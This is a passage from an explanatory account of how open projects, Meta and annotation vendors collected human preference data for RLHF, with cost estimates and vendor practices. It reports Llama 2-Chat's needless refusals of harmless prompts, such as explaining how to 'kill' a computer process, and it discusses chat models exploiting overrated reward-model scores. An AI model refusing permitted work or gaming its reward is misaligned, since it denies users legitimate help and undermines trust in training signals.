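CarperAI did release its training library, trlX. It also opened a small code repository named after InstructGPT, where CarperAI (2022) listed open research questions under the placeholder title "BigModelName." The repository last changed on November 8, 2022. In April 2023, Stability AI, which CarperAI had joined, presented the 13-billion-parameter StableVicuna as the first large open chatbot trained with RLHF. The 70-billion-parameter model never appeared, nor did any comparisons from Scale or Humanloop.

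Louis Castricato, who founded CarperAI, described some of the group's difficulties in Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*. Running PPO on models with 70 to 100 billion parameters typically took about 100 GPUs. The team had to train the value model separately before it could start training the policy. One program generated the answers and another updated the model, and the team never found an efficient way to copy the changing weights between them.

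ChatGPT then brought CarperAI a lot of attention, mostly from people who wanted help with models of a few hundred million parameters, but the team had designed trlX for companies with a thousand processors. Castricato left in the summer of 2023. He did not say why the big model never appeared, but his account suggests that CarperAI was still working on the engineering when it would have needed to start using human comparisons.

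StableVicuna relied entirely on data from elsewhere. It started from Vicuna, which had already learned from ChatGPT conversations. CarperAI fine-tuned it further on OpenAssistant's conversations, Alpaca's examples and 437,605 exchanges generated with GPT-3.5 Turbo. (The download page, CarperAI's *StableVicuna-13B*, attributes these exchanges to GPT-4 instead.)

StableVicuna's reward model learned from about 517,000 comparisons. Two thirds came from a Stanford collection that infers preferences from votes on Reddit, 31% from Anthropic and just over 1% from OpenAssistant. None of them compared StableVicuna's own answers. CarperAI wrote that it had not studied how the training affected the model's behavior or toxicity. StableVicuna showed that outsiders could run all three stages of RLHF on a 13-billion-parameter model, but it did not show what new human feedback would have added.

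### OpenAssistant's volunteers

OpenAssistant, a project of the German nonprofit LAION, collected new data from more than 13,000 volunteers. They wrote about 161,000 messages in 35 languages and gave them about 461,000 quality ratings. The project released the data in April 2023 under a license that allowed commercial use.

One volunteer wrote a prompt, others wrote competing replies as the assistant, and someone else could continue from any of these replies, so the conversations branched like trees. Other volunteers rated the messages and ranked the competing replies, and the software combined their rankings into a single ranking.

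On average, each volunteer contributed about 12 messages and 35 ratings. Each message received nearly three ratings, more than OpenAI's usual one label per comparison. But OpenAI's labelers had worked for months and discussed difficult cases with researchers. A volunteer who wrote a dozen messages had little chance to learn a common standard, even with written guidelines. Volunteers were also a narrow group. Of the 226 who answered a survey, 89% were men, and the median age was 26.

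The collection produced very few comparisons for its size, because a ranking requires at least two replies to the same message. StableVicuna's developers got only 7,213 preference examples from it. Because people wrote the replies, the comparisons were also off-policy for every model from the start.

The project's first paper reported that people preferred its 12-billion-parameter SFT model's answers to ChatGPT's in 48.3% of comparisons, a surprisingly good result for a model of that size. The Berkeley researchers soon showed that a fluent imitation can easily impress such judges. The revised paper omitted the figure from its summary and compared more models.

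OpenAssistant also trained a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model with RLHF. It scored higher than the SFT version in a chat test with an AI judge, about the same on academic tests, and slightly lower on programming. An SFT model built on a different base model, Falcon, beat both in the chat test. RLHF seems to have helped somewhat with chat, but the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the volunteers' rankings, because the reward model was also trained on Anthropic's and other public comparisons.

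### Could a few good examples replace comparisons?

Other projects collected only demonstrations. In March and April 2023, the software company Databricks had its employees write about 15,000 prompts and answers for its model Dolly. Databricks had more than 5,000 employees and ran a contest that rewarded the most productive contributors. It told them not to use generative AI or copy from websites other than Wikipedia. The employees did not compare answers, so Databricks did not train a reward model or use RLHF.

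Databricks could release both the data and the model for commercial use, which had been its main purpose. It did not claim that the model was especially good. On some benchmarks, the 12-billion-parameter Dolly did worse than an earlier 6-billion-parameter version that Databricks had trained on Alpaca's data. The two had different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using human-written answers, but it gives no sign that human authorship alone made the data better.

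A month later, Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta and several universities argued in *LIMA* that even 15,000 examples were more than a developer needed. They fine-tuned the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves in a consistent style and adapted 50 from a collection of academic tasks. They proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge before post-training, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style to use with people.

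Zhou and colleagues asked people to compare LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. The judges rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's text-davinci-003. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples from 2,000 to 32,000 did not improve results.

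These results support careful selection of training examples, but they don't show that preference comparisons are unnecessary. The percentages include ties, and the judges preferred GPT-4 outright in 57% of cases. Zhou and colleagues didn't apply RLHF to LIMA, so they couldn't measure what it would have added. OpenAI had compared models with and without RLHF, and its labelers clearly preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model.

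LIMA was also less robust than a commercial product, as the researchers acknowledged. It gave unsafe answers to some harmful requests, and an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could produce a weak answer. Some gaps were easy to close, but someone had to notice each one and write examples for it. Adding 30 example dialogues, for instance, raised the share of excellent replies in longer conversations from 45% to 76%. Lambert recalls that many early papers tried to approximate RLHF with a small amount of instruction tuning, and says later work repeatedly found that developers could not easily skip preference training.

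### What Hugging Face learned as a buyer

In 2023 Hugging Face tried to buy human data in much the same way as the big labs. Lambert, who set up its RLHF team, is unusually open about how it went.

Hugging Face published some of the data it bought as No Robots, a set of 10,000 instructions with answers by skilled writers. The *Dataset Card for No Robots* says the team modeled the set on InstructGPT's demonstrations. Nearly half the examples, 4,560, ask for a piece of writing, and only 350 involve programming. The license forbids commercial use.

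In the Castricato interview, Lambert called No Robots "obviously our most valuable data" but said that its benefits showed up on "zero benchmarks." The mix of tasks may partly explain this, because the common benchmarks tested knowledge, mathematics and programming more than writing. The team could see an improvement when they read the answers, but they had no benchmark score to justify buying more data.

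Comparisons caused more trouble. According to *Futures of the data foundry business model*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, Hugging Face received weekly batches of comparisons of its own models' answers for six weeks. The first weeks were for adjusting the task, and the team hoped to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. The team never saw meaningful gains on its evaluations, because it was not yet prepared to use the data well.

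If a team can't train and test a new model between batches, the answers compared in the next batch come from an old or poor model. Lambert describes first-time buyers who, in the last weeks of a contract, have to keep collecting comparisons from models they don't trust.

The quality of the answers being compared was another problem. In *RLHF 201*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, Lambert divided comparisons into those between two good answers, a good and a bad one, and two bad ones. Much of Hugging Face's data compared two bad answers, and the team doubted that it could use that data. Lambert suspected that OpenAssistant had the same problem, while companies such as OpenAI had learned to collect mostly comparisons between good answers.

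A reward model can learn from two bad answers, because one may be less wrong. But *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that DPO also depends on how good the preferred answer is. A newcomer with a weak model pays the same labelers for less useful data than a laboratory whose strong model automatically avoids most pairs of bad answers.

Even experienced teams had trouble telling how their data affected their models. Castricato told Interconnects that he had trained several models on the same preference dataset, removing a different random 10% each time. He could see that the models behaved differently, but he could hardly describe the differences and had almost no way of knowing which missing examples had caused them.

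### NVIDIA's smaller, more carefully checked datasets

NVIDIA, which makes most of the processors used for AI training, had the money and the engineers to collect human feedback itself. In June 2024 it released HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of answers, under a license that allowed commercial use. Most of the prompts came from ShareGPT. Many of the answers came from NVIDIA's own models, and most of the rest came from Mixtral, an open model by the French company Mistral.

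Scale AI supplied the labelers. At least three of them rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. When they disagreed strongly, two more people rated the answer. NVIDIA then averaged the three ratings closest together, which can discard a correct minority opinion.

NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter reward model on these ratings. It scored 92.0% on RewardBench, the highest result at the time, though the ratings covered only a small fraction as many answer pairs as Anthropic's 2022 dataset. That October, NVIDIA added direct comparisons. Labelers looked at the same pairs again, chose the better answer, marked how much better it was and explained why. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on both the ratings and the comparisons scored 94.1%.

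High RewardBench scores don't reliably lead to better assistants, but NVIDIA also used this reward model to train one with reinforcement learning. The training started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Meta's finished assistant, and raised its score from 55.7 to 85.0 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests graded by an AI judge. This is the clearest success among the open collections, although AI judges tend to favor longer and more elaborate answers. Meta had also already trained the starting model on its own private human data, so while 10,000 careful pairs greatly changed a good assistant, the result doesn't show that they could replace its earlier training.

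HelpSteer3, which followed in 2025, is larger and more specialized, with more than 40,000 comparisons on general questions, science, programming and requests in languages other than English. As assistants improved, ordinary labelers could no longer judge many of their answers. NVIDIA recruited labelers with suitable skills for each area. It reported that the resulting reward models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two harder tests, about 10 points above earlier reward models.

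### Why a public comparison dataset ages

A public dataset goes stale for a new model just as comparisons do during PPO, because the new model writes different answers.

Suppose a reward model considers only length and correctness, with weights $w_L$ and $w_C$. In an old dataset, one answer in each pair is short and wrong, and the other is one unit longer and correct. Labelers prefer the second, and the difference in scores is:

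$$r_{\text{correct}} - r_{\text{wrong}} = w_L + w_C$$

If training makes this sum 2, the reward model gives the correct answer an 88% chance of winning. But the data fixes only the sum, so $w_L$ could be 1.5 and $w_C$ only 0.5. Now a newer model writes a correct answer that is one unit shorter than its wrong one. The difference becomes:

$$w_C - w_L = 0.5 - 1.5 = -1$$

The chance that the reward model prefers the correct answer drops to 27%, worse than a coin toss, even though it was accurate on the old answers and no label was wrong. Reinforcement learning would then train the new model to write longer answers.

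At SaluteDevices, a company in Moscow, Kutalev and Markoff first trained a reward model on answers from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama, Mistral and other models (*Investigating on RLHF methodology*, 2024). When they tested it on pairs of answers from their own model, it agreed with human labelers only 56% of the time.

They then divided the data into ten task types, gave labelers separate criteria for each and balanced the data so that the longer answer won only half the time. The table shows the reward model's accuracy as a simple average over the ten types.

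| Source of the answers tested | Longer answer was better | Shorter answer was better |
|---|---|---|
| Other models, as in training | 80% | 67% |
| The team's own model | 66% | 46% |

The reward model relied on more than length when it judged answers like those in its training data. But when it judged the team's own answers, it failed to pick the better one more than half the time if that answer was shorter. For summaries, it picked the better one in only 34% of these cases.

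Some of this decline may have occurred because the second test was harder, since two answers from one model are often more alike than answers from GPT-4 and an early Llama. But a team that wants to improve its own model has to tell such similar answers apart. Kutalev and Markoff proposed a cheaper remedy than collecting everything again: filtering the comparisons by perplexity, a measure of how well their own model predicts the text.

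Old comparison data keeps some value. Huang and colleagues built a good summarizer in 2024 with comparisons from 2020, and the best-performing dataset in Ivison and colleagues' tests contained no answers by the model being trained. Lambert uses "on-policy" loosely, for answers from the same family of models, so a dataset can stay useful for a few closely related versions. Prompts stay useful longer than comparisons because a developer can have a new model answer them. Demonstrations do too, because supervised fine-tuning doesn't depend on which answers the model would have written itself.

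The original collector therefore keeps an advantage even after releasing its data. To catch up, someone training a different model needs to be able to collect new comparisons, and the released data doesn't give them that ability.

### Has anyone released both the data and the method?

Open projects have rarely published their human data. Dingemanse (2023) surveyed the first open alternatives to ChatGPT and found that few shared their instruction-tuning data. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He names the HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of such data.

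Taken literally, this claim is too strong. OpenAssistant published its volunteers' rankings, its guidelines, the software it used to collect them and models trained with RLHF. NVIDIA published HelpSteer2, described how labelers had produced it and released models trained on it. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says more cautiously that "very few" open models meet this standard, and gives HelpSteer as the best example.

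The stricter version holds if all the human preferences that shaped a model must be open. OpenAssistant's reward models also used comparisons collected by other groups, and NVIDIA's assistant inherited Meta's private data. According to Lambert, many new teams now avoid the problem by using AI feedback or someone else's reward model.

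## What did Meta have to do to train Llama 2-Chat?

Meta had a strong base model of its own, engineers who could retrain it between batches of comparisons, and money for labelers, all of which the open projects lacked. In July 2023 it released the Llama 2 base models and Llama 2-Chat, the assistants it had built from them. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) gave the fullest public account yet of how a company collects human preferences on a large scale. Meta's labelers made 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches.

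### From written answers to comparisons

Meta began supervised fine-tuning with public instruction datasets, but found that many of them lacked variety and quality, especially for conversation. It set aside millions of these examples and paid vendors for new prompts and answers. The new set was smaller but gave notably better results, and Meta stopped collecting at 27,540 examples, about twice as many as OpenAI had used for InstructGPT.

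Data from different vendors led to markedly different models. Touvron and colleagues name no vendors and give no figures, so a newcomer learns that it must check the data it buys, but not what to look for. Lambert said on Latent Space's *Llama 2* podcast episode, recorded at the release, that two competing vendors, Surge AI and Scale AI, seemed to be claiming a part in the work. Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI in 2025.

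To check the written examples, the team compared 180 of them with answers from the model it had just fine-tuned. The model's answers were often about as good. More examples of the same standard would have taught the model little, so Meta shifted its effort to collecting human preference comparisons.

Many of the researchers had wanted to rely on written answers, because each one carries more information than a choice between two, and they thought reinforcement learning was unstable. Touvron and colleagues give two reasons for changing their minds. Labelers' writing varies a great deal, and a model trained to imitate it learns the bad answers along with the good ones. The model is also limited by how well the best labelers can write. Someone who can't write a good poem may still be able to tell which of two is better, so comparisons can reward answers that no labeler would have written.

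The researchers also called reinforcement learning cheap and quick for what it achieved, but they did not test this by spending the same sum on written answers and on comparisons. Their check of 180 examples is evidence against buying more written answers of the same kind, though better writers might still have helped.

### One round of collection

A labeler writes a prompt, and two versions of the chat model answer it at different temperatures (a setting that controls how random the wording is) so that the answers are not too alike. The labeler picks the better answer and rates it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better or unsure". OpenAI's labelers had ranked up to nine answers to one prompt, but Meta used pairs because it wanted as many different prompts as possible.

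Labelers followed separate instructions for safety. They wrote prompts meant to provoke an unsafe answer, for example through role-play or a false premise, and chose the safer reply. They also recorded which replies were safe. In 18% of these comparisons only the preferred reply was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. The team left out pairs in which a labeler had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one.

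Labelers had to pass four tests to get this work:

- a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing;
- 42 questions, mostly on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, with at least 80% agreement with Meta's criteria;
- 31 questions on judging quality, with more than 26 answers matching those of Meta's own team;
- written answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts, with an average grade above 4.

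Content managers also reviewed written work by hand. They corrected small mistakes and returned weak answers with comments.

Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches. OpenAI had also chosen to collect in batches, after its trouble with live collection in 2019. As the comparisons came in, Meta's team trained better reward models, used them to improve the chat model, and had labelers compare the improved model's answers in later batches. This produced five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. During labeling, the team also compared each new version with the previous one, which tested it on new prompts at no extra cost.

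The first batch contained 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356, because Meta kept adding labelers and they got faster with practice. If one comparison took five minutes, the first batch would have taken 12 people a 40-hour week, and the last would have taken about 520 people the same time. Labelers started with simple prompts and moved on to harder ones.

The table compares the result with the public datasets that Meta also used.

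| Dataset | Comparisons | Average turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1,418,091 | 3.9 |
| Stack Exchange | 1,038,480 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI, summaries | 176,625 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless | 166,353 | 3.0 |
| Stanford, Reddit | 74,882 | 1.0 |
| Synthetic, GPT-J | 33,139 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI, WebGPT | 13,333 | 1.0 |

Together, the public datasets were slightly larger than Meta's. But most of the public comparisons come from forum posts, and only Anthropic's data contains longer conversations with an assistant.

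### Why old comparisons mislead the reward model

Comparisons become outdated as the chat model changes, and Touvron and colleagues warn that the reward model's accuracy can then drop quickly. Training makes this worse because the chat model learns from the highest-scoring answers, which tend to be the ones the reward model overrates most. Suppose ten answers are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The top answer will then score about 1.5 points above the average through error alone. With 100 answers, it will score about 2.5 points above.

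Meta bought more comparisons each week, but as the chat model improved, labelers found it harder to choose between answers. They marked fewer answers as significantly better, and the share marked "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply.

Meta also checked whether the chat model was exploiting its reward model. Three labelers graded each answer in a set on a seven-point scale, and the reward model's scores rose with their grades. Meta then checked progress with a second reward model, trained on public data, and found no divergence. But it didn't publish a run that used only old comparisons, so the paper doesn't show how much the weekly updates helped.

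### Two reward models and a margin

Meta built its reward models from copies of the chat model so that both would have the same factual knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge might give higher scores to made-up facts.

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two goals can conflict. For example, a clear explanation of how swindlers set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

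Both learned from the same loss as InstructGPT's reward model, with an added margin $m$ that depended on how strongly the labeler preferred the answer:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

In the smaller of two versions Meta tested, the margin $m$ is 1 for "significantly better," 2/3 for "better," 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for the weakest preference. If the preferred answer scores 1.2 points higher, the loss without a margin is 0.26. With the margin, it rises to 0.35 for "slightly better" and 0.60 for "significantly better." Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when the labeler saw a large difference.

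The margin raised the helpfulness model's accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%, so an outsider who left it out would have lost half a point. Tripling the margin improved accuracy on clear cases a little more but slightly reduced it on near-ties. The safety labels helped more, since adding a term that taught the safety model to recognize unsafe answers raised the share it caught from 73.0% to 90.4%.

The table shows how often each final reward model agreed with the labelers on its own kind of comparison.

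| Labeler's preference | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 64.5% |

These averages are low, given that guessing gives 50%, probably because Meta's pairs were harder to tell apart than Anthropic's. The helpfulness model reached 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4, asked to choose the better answer, agreed with Meta's labelers on 58.6% of helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of safety pairs. OpenAssistant's public reward model agreed with them on 53.8% and 53.4%, but it was a much smaller model, so its low scores can't be attributed to its data alone.

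Meta may have needed a separate reward model less for safety than for helpfulness. The helpfulness model scored 62.8% on safety comparisons, almost as high as the safety model, while the safety model scored only 56.2% on helpfulness. However, the helpfulness model was also trained on some safety data, and the paper reports no test of a single model trained for both goals.

The reward model's accuracy was still rising when Meta stopped collecting preference data. Touvron and colleagues wrote that, other things being equal, any improvement in the reward model directly improves the chat model. Ivison and colleagues later found a much weaker connection between the two. This may be partly because Meta measured accuracy on answers from its own chat models, whereas public tests of reward models use answers from other models.

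### Picking the best answer, then PPO

For the first four versions, Meta used a method simpler than PPO called rejection sampling. The chat model writes $K$ answers to a prompt, and the reward model selects the one with the highest score:

$$y^* = \underset{y_1,\dots,y_K}{\arg\max}\; r_\theta(x,y_k)$$

The team then fine-tuned the model on the selected answers, as it had on written examples. In rejection sampling, the model writes all the answers before fine-tuning begins, whereas in PPO it writes one answer per prompt and is updated after each batch, so later answers come from an already improved model.

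Only the 70-billion-parameter model went through rejection sampling. The smaller ones learned from its selected answers, so Meta was distilling its own model.

The researchers found some problems only by reading the models' answers. RLHF-V3, which was trained only on answers from the previous version, had become worse at writing rhymes. They fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. Early models also forgot instructions such as "act as Napoleon" as a conversation went on. In a human evaluation, they could still refer to the instruction 10% of the time at the fourth turn and never at the sixth.

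To correct this, the team attached the instruction to every user message while generating practice conversations. It then removed all but the first copy and trained the model on the final replies. The new model kept following the instruction for at least 20 turns.

For RLHF-V5, Meta added PPO after rejection sampling. It combined the two reward models as follows:

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_{\text{safety}}(x,y) & \text{if the prompt is marked as risky or } r_{\text{safety}}(x,y)<0.15\\ r_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

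The Ponzi answer's safety score of 0.21 is above the threshold, so its reward would be 0.98 if the prompt were unmarked but 0.21 if it were marked as risky. Marking prompts mattered because the threshold alone caught only 55% of unsafe answers. The team then normalized the scores and subtracted a KL penalty, as OpenAI had done.

One PPO step on the largest model took about 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 steps lasted roughly 18 to 37 hours. At first, splitting the model across many processors made text generation about 20 times slower. Meta's engineers solved this by assembling the full weights on each machine before generation and clearing them afterwards. CarperAI had struggled with a similar problem.

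PPO contributed less than its reputation suggests. According to Meta's own reward models, the chat model had overtaken ChatGPT by RLHF-V3, when Meta was still using only rejection sampling. In *Llama 2*, his Interconnects analysis from the week of the release, Lambert describes PPO's effect as a small nudge. Meta seems to have got most of its improvement from rejection sampling, which is hardly more complicated than supervised fine-tuning but depends on a reward model good enough to pick the right answers.

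### Did it match ChatGPT?

Meta asked people to compare the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT (represented by the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo). Three people judged each pair of answers, across more than 4,000 prompts. Llama 2-Chat won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest Llama 2-Chat won more than 60%.

The human evaluation was close enough for its result to depend on details of the test. Meta had given both models the same opening instructions about being helpful, honest and safe. When it removed them for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's share of wins rose to 44%, an increase more than twice the gap between the two models in the main test. The judges also agreed least when the models were closely matched, as these were.

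Style may have helped Llama 2-Chat as well. On some factual questions, judges chose Llama 2-Chat for how it phrased the answer. The Berkeley researchers had warned that judges could mistake style for ability, but in these cases Meta had checked that both models' answers were correct.

Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts included no programming. On a standard programming test, the Llama 2 base model solved 29.9% of problems, against 48.1% for GPT-3.5. Lambert told Latent Space that vendors had few labelers who could program, which made comparisons of code slow to collect.

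Llama 2-Chat could also be too cautious. In Meta's tests, it wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts, but a much larger share of harmless prompts containing words that sounded dangerous. Users found needless refusals within a day. One of the podcast's hosts had seen it refuse to explain how to "kill" a computer process, and the programmer Simon Willison said it had called a request for all the animal emoji disrespectful.

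Despite these reservations, Meta had roughly matched ChatGPT in ordinary conversation less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, using mostly published methods. That counts against the idea that OpenAI's papers had left out an essential step. But Meta wasn't a typical newcomer. It had a new base model, experienced researchers and a very large dataset, so its success can't show which of these mattered most.

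### What did the comparisons cost?

Meta did not say what it paid. The best-known estimates come from Lambert, who was buying much less data for Hugging Face at the time. He told Latent Space that he had scaled up from that contract, and that a total on the order of $10 million was a safe guess. The podcast's notes give about $20 million, which appears to be another version of his estimate.

Lambert's article for Interconnects gives a figure of about $25 million in its summary, but both $20 million and "$8million+" in the text. In a correction the day after the release, Lambert explained that he had been off by a factor of two because he had counted prompts instead of comparisons. The $8 million is presumably the corrected figure, although it is less than half of either of the others.

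Dividing each total by Meta's 1,418,091 comparisons gives a price per comparison, which readers can check against wages. The last column assumes that a labeler earns $20 an hour.

| Total cost | Cost per comparison | Working time this would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $5.64 | 17 minutes |
| $10 million | $7.05 | 21 minutes |
| $20 million | $14.10 | 42 minutes |
| $25 million | $17.63 | 53 minutes |

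Two average-length answers in Meta's data total about 350 words and take around two minutes to read. With time to write a prompt and think, five minutes per comparison seems reasonable and ten seems generous. WebGPT's comparisons took ten minutes, but its labelers also had to check sources.

At $20 an hour, five minutes of work costs $1.67 and ten minutes costs $3.33. Wages for the whole dataset would then be $2.4 million to $4.7 million. A bill of $8 million would be roughly two to three times the wages, and a bill of $20 million would be four to eight times. The rest of the bill would have to cover recruiting, testing, reviewing, rejected work and the vendors' profits.

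Higher wages or having several people label each pair would narrow the gap. Lambert wrote that three people voted on each pair, but the paper describes three judges only for evaluations. If he was right, each comparison took at least 15 minutes of work, and wages alone would reach about $7 million. Otherwise, $20 million looks high, and a figure nearer $10 million is easier to explain.

Even the lower estimates for the human data probably exceed the cost of pretraining compute. Meta reports using 3.3 million GPU-hours to pretrain all four sizes of base model. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that is about $5 million, not counting failed runs and experiments. Meta could afford the human data, but it cost many times what open groups could spend.

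Lambert thought one to three people could produce a good instruction-tuned model, but that the kind of RLHF used for Llama 2-Chat needed at least six to ten. The Llama 2 paper has 68 authors, although many of them worked on other parts of the project.

### What Meta published and what it kept

Meta released the weights of its base and chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Companies could use them commercially unless their products had at least 700 million monthly users. The paper gives the learning rates, the data mixtures, the margins, the size of every batch and the tests for labelers.

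Meta kept the comparisons, the written examples, both reward models and the full labeling instructions private. It also held back the 34-billion-parameter version because it lacked time to test its safety thoroughly. Meta doesn't state in the paper how many labelers worked on the project or what they earned.

With the weights, outsiders could have Llama 2-Chat write pairs of answers, pay people to compare them and continue training the same model. This had been impossible with InstructGPT. They would still have had to work out for themselves what to ask labelers for next.

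Lambert told Latent Space that the buyer reads samples from each batch, trains a model, sees what it lacks and asks the vendor to change the next batch. He thought it had probably taken Meta weeks or months to collect all its data this way. The paper mentions the move to harder prompts and longer conversations but few other decisions of this kind. Lambert wrote in his article that he wanted somebody to publish what happened to the data and training at each step, so that others would know which signs to look for.

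Some know-how had been spreading privately, and people without friends at the AI labs had to wait for the paper to learn it. Lambert writes that friends at OpenAI and Anthropic had already told him how much depended on the reward model, and that Meta was now saying so publicly.

### What changed with Llama 3

Meta later simplified the algorithm. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published in July 2024, describes six rounds of post-training that used DPO instead of PPO. The researchers found that DPO needed less compute for very large models and did better at following instructions. They also dropped the margin because it helped less as the dataset grew.

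The comparisons became more demanding. After choosing an answer, labelers could edit it, which gave a ranking of three: the edited answer, the chosen one and the rejected one. The team discarded pairs that labelers had considered nearly equal, which had become common in Llama 2's later batches. The team trained the reward model on comparisons from every round but used mainly the latest ones for DPO.

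For Llama 3, Meta relied even less on answers written by people. For most of the human-written prompts used in supervised fine-tuning, the current model produced between 10 and 30 answers and the reward model picked one. Thomas Scialom, one of the Llama 2 paper's two corresponding authors, said in a podcast interview that year that Llama 3's post-training had used essentially no answers written by people. He argued, as the earlier paper had, that people are better at judging answers than at writing them. The Llama 3 paper does mention a small amount of human-curated data. Meta still paid people to compare answers, and again released the models without the comparison data.

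## What do annotation vendors sell, and can a newcomer buy it?

Meta could collect 1.4 million comparisons because annotation vendors found, tested and paid the labelers. In principle these vendors will work for anyone with a budget, so a newcomer might be able to buy what OpenAI and Meta kept private.

### Buying six weeks of comparisons

Lambert illustrates such a purchase with an example contract for about $500,000 that delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks.

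The buyer first has to find a vendor with spare capacity. Vendors can organize only so many good labelers at once, so they favor customers with large budgets, well-known names or the prospect of bigger orders later. Lambert compares this to getting NVIDIA's newest processors, where it helps to know people. A team with a reputation may get a discount on its first batches, and an unknown one may have to wait. Even with a signed contract, some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

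The buyer and vendor then agree on detailed labeling instructions and a schedule. The buyer has to book labelers for mathematics or programming weeks ahead. If the new model is late, the buyer can't always postpone the labeling, because the vendor has planned its workforce weeks or months in advance.

The buyer and vendor spend the first weeks narrowing down what the buyer wants and how labelers should do the task. The buyer should expect to discard more of these early batches for poor quality than later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the buyer hopes to see the comparisons improve its model.

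### Why a buyer without a pipeline wastes the data

Hugging Face went through six such weeks without seeing that improvement. A vendor can correct its labelers only if the buyer explains what is wrong, and the buyer often can't tell until it has trained a model on the batch and tested it. The later this feedback arrives, the less of the contracted work it can improve.

Suppose the six batches cost the same, about $83,000 each, and the first arrives at the end of week one. A team that needs one week to train and test can change its requests from the third batch on, so it can apply what it has learned to about $333,000 of its spending. A team that needs four weeks can improve only the last batch, and one that needs five gets its results too late to improve any.

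Lambert therefore advises buyers to have their training code, tests and a plan for acting on the results ready before the first delivery. He adds in his lecture slides, *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, that even simple comparisons need "a robust, existing post-training recipe" to fit into. This is hard for a newcomer, because a team normally develops such a recipe by working with this kind of data. A newcomer could practise on Anthropic's public comparisons, which would expose broken code but would not show what its own model needs.

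Experienced buyers waste data too. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of data has probably never gone into a final model, and calls this a cost of doing business. Written example answers are a safer purchase because they don't depend on the current version of the buyer's model.

### Why buyers often can't publish what they bought

Vendors' standard contracts often prohibit the buyer from releasing the data. Lambert doesn't give the vendors' reasons, but one may be that a dataset anyone can download is worth little, both to customers who buy ready-made data and to those who want exclusivity. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports gross margins of 80 to 90% on ready-made data that the vendor Micro1 can sell to several customers. American laboratories may pay four or five times as much for an exclusive product, according to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*.

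Buyers can sometimes negotiate different terms. NVIDIA published the HelpSteer2 dataset, for which Scale supplied the labelers, and Hugging Face published the No Robots dataset. A team unknown to vendors has less bargaining power.

### From comparisons to practice environments

In the early years of the boom, vendors such as Scale AI hired people in poorer countries for fairly simple jobs, according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*. Scale hired them through a platform called Remotasks. Surge AI's equivalent, Data Annotation Tech, was smaller and recruited more selectively. The feature article *Feeding the machine* reports that it also had tighter quality controls and paid better, around $30 an hour. Mercor, founded in 2023 to make recruiting software, now supplies lawyers, doctors, researchers and other specialists.

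As their workforce changed, vendors began to sell rubrics as well as comparisons, because a comparison shows which of two legal memos an expert preferred but not why. A rubric lists criteria for grading answers to a particular task. One for reviewing a contract might award three points for noticing that the contract doesn't limit liability and deduct two for citing a repealed law. The buyer can use the same rubric to grade answers written later.

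Vendors also sell reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practices a task and receives a score. To teach a model to make good slides, for example, a vendor might build a copy of PowerPoint and have consultants and designers write the scoring rubric. In a programming environment, the model gets software with a known bug and earns a reward if its changes make the failing tests pass without breaking any others.

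Good tasks are hard to find even when the raw material is free. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that SWE-rebench, a public project, started with 450,000 proposed code changes and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, less than 5%. They count more than 35 companies selling RL environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. A working copy of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds.

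The most elaborate environments cost far more. Notes by bayesiansapien (2026) on a post by Lambert quote prices above $10 million for a single environment and report that OpenAI and Anthropic spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor entered this business in July 2026 by buying Deeptune, a startup that Mercor's chief executive had backed.

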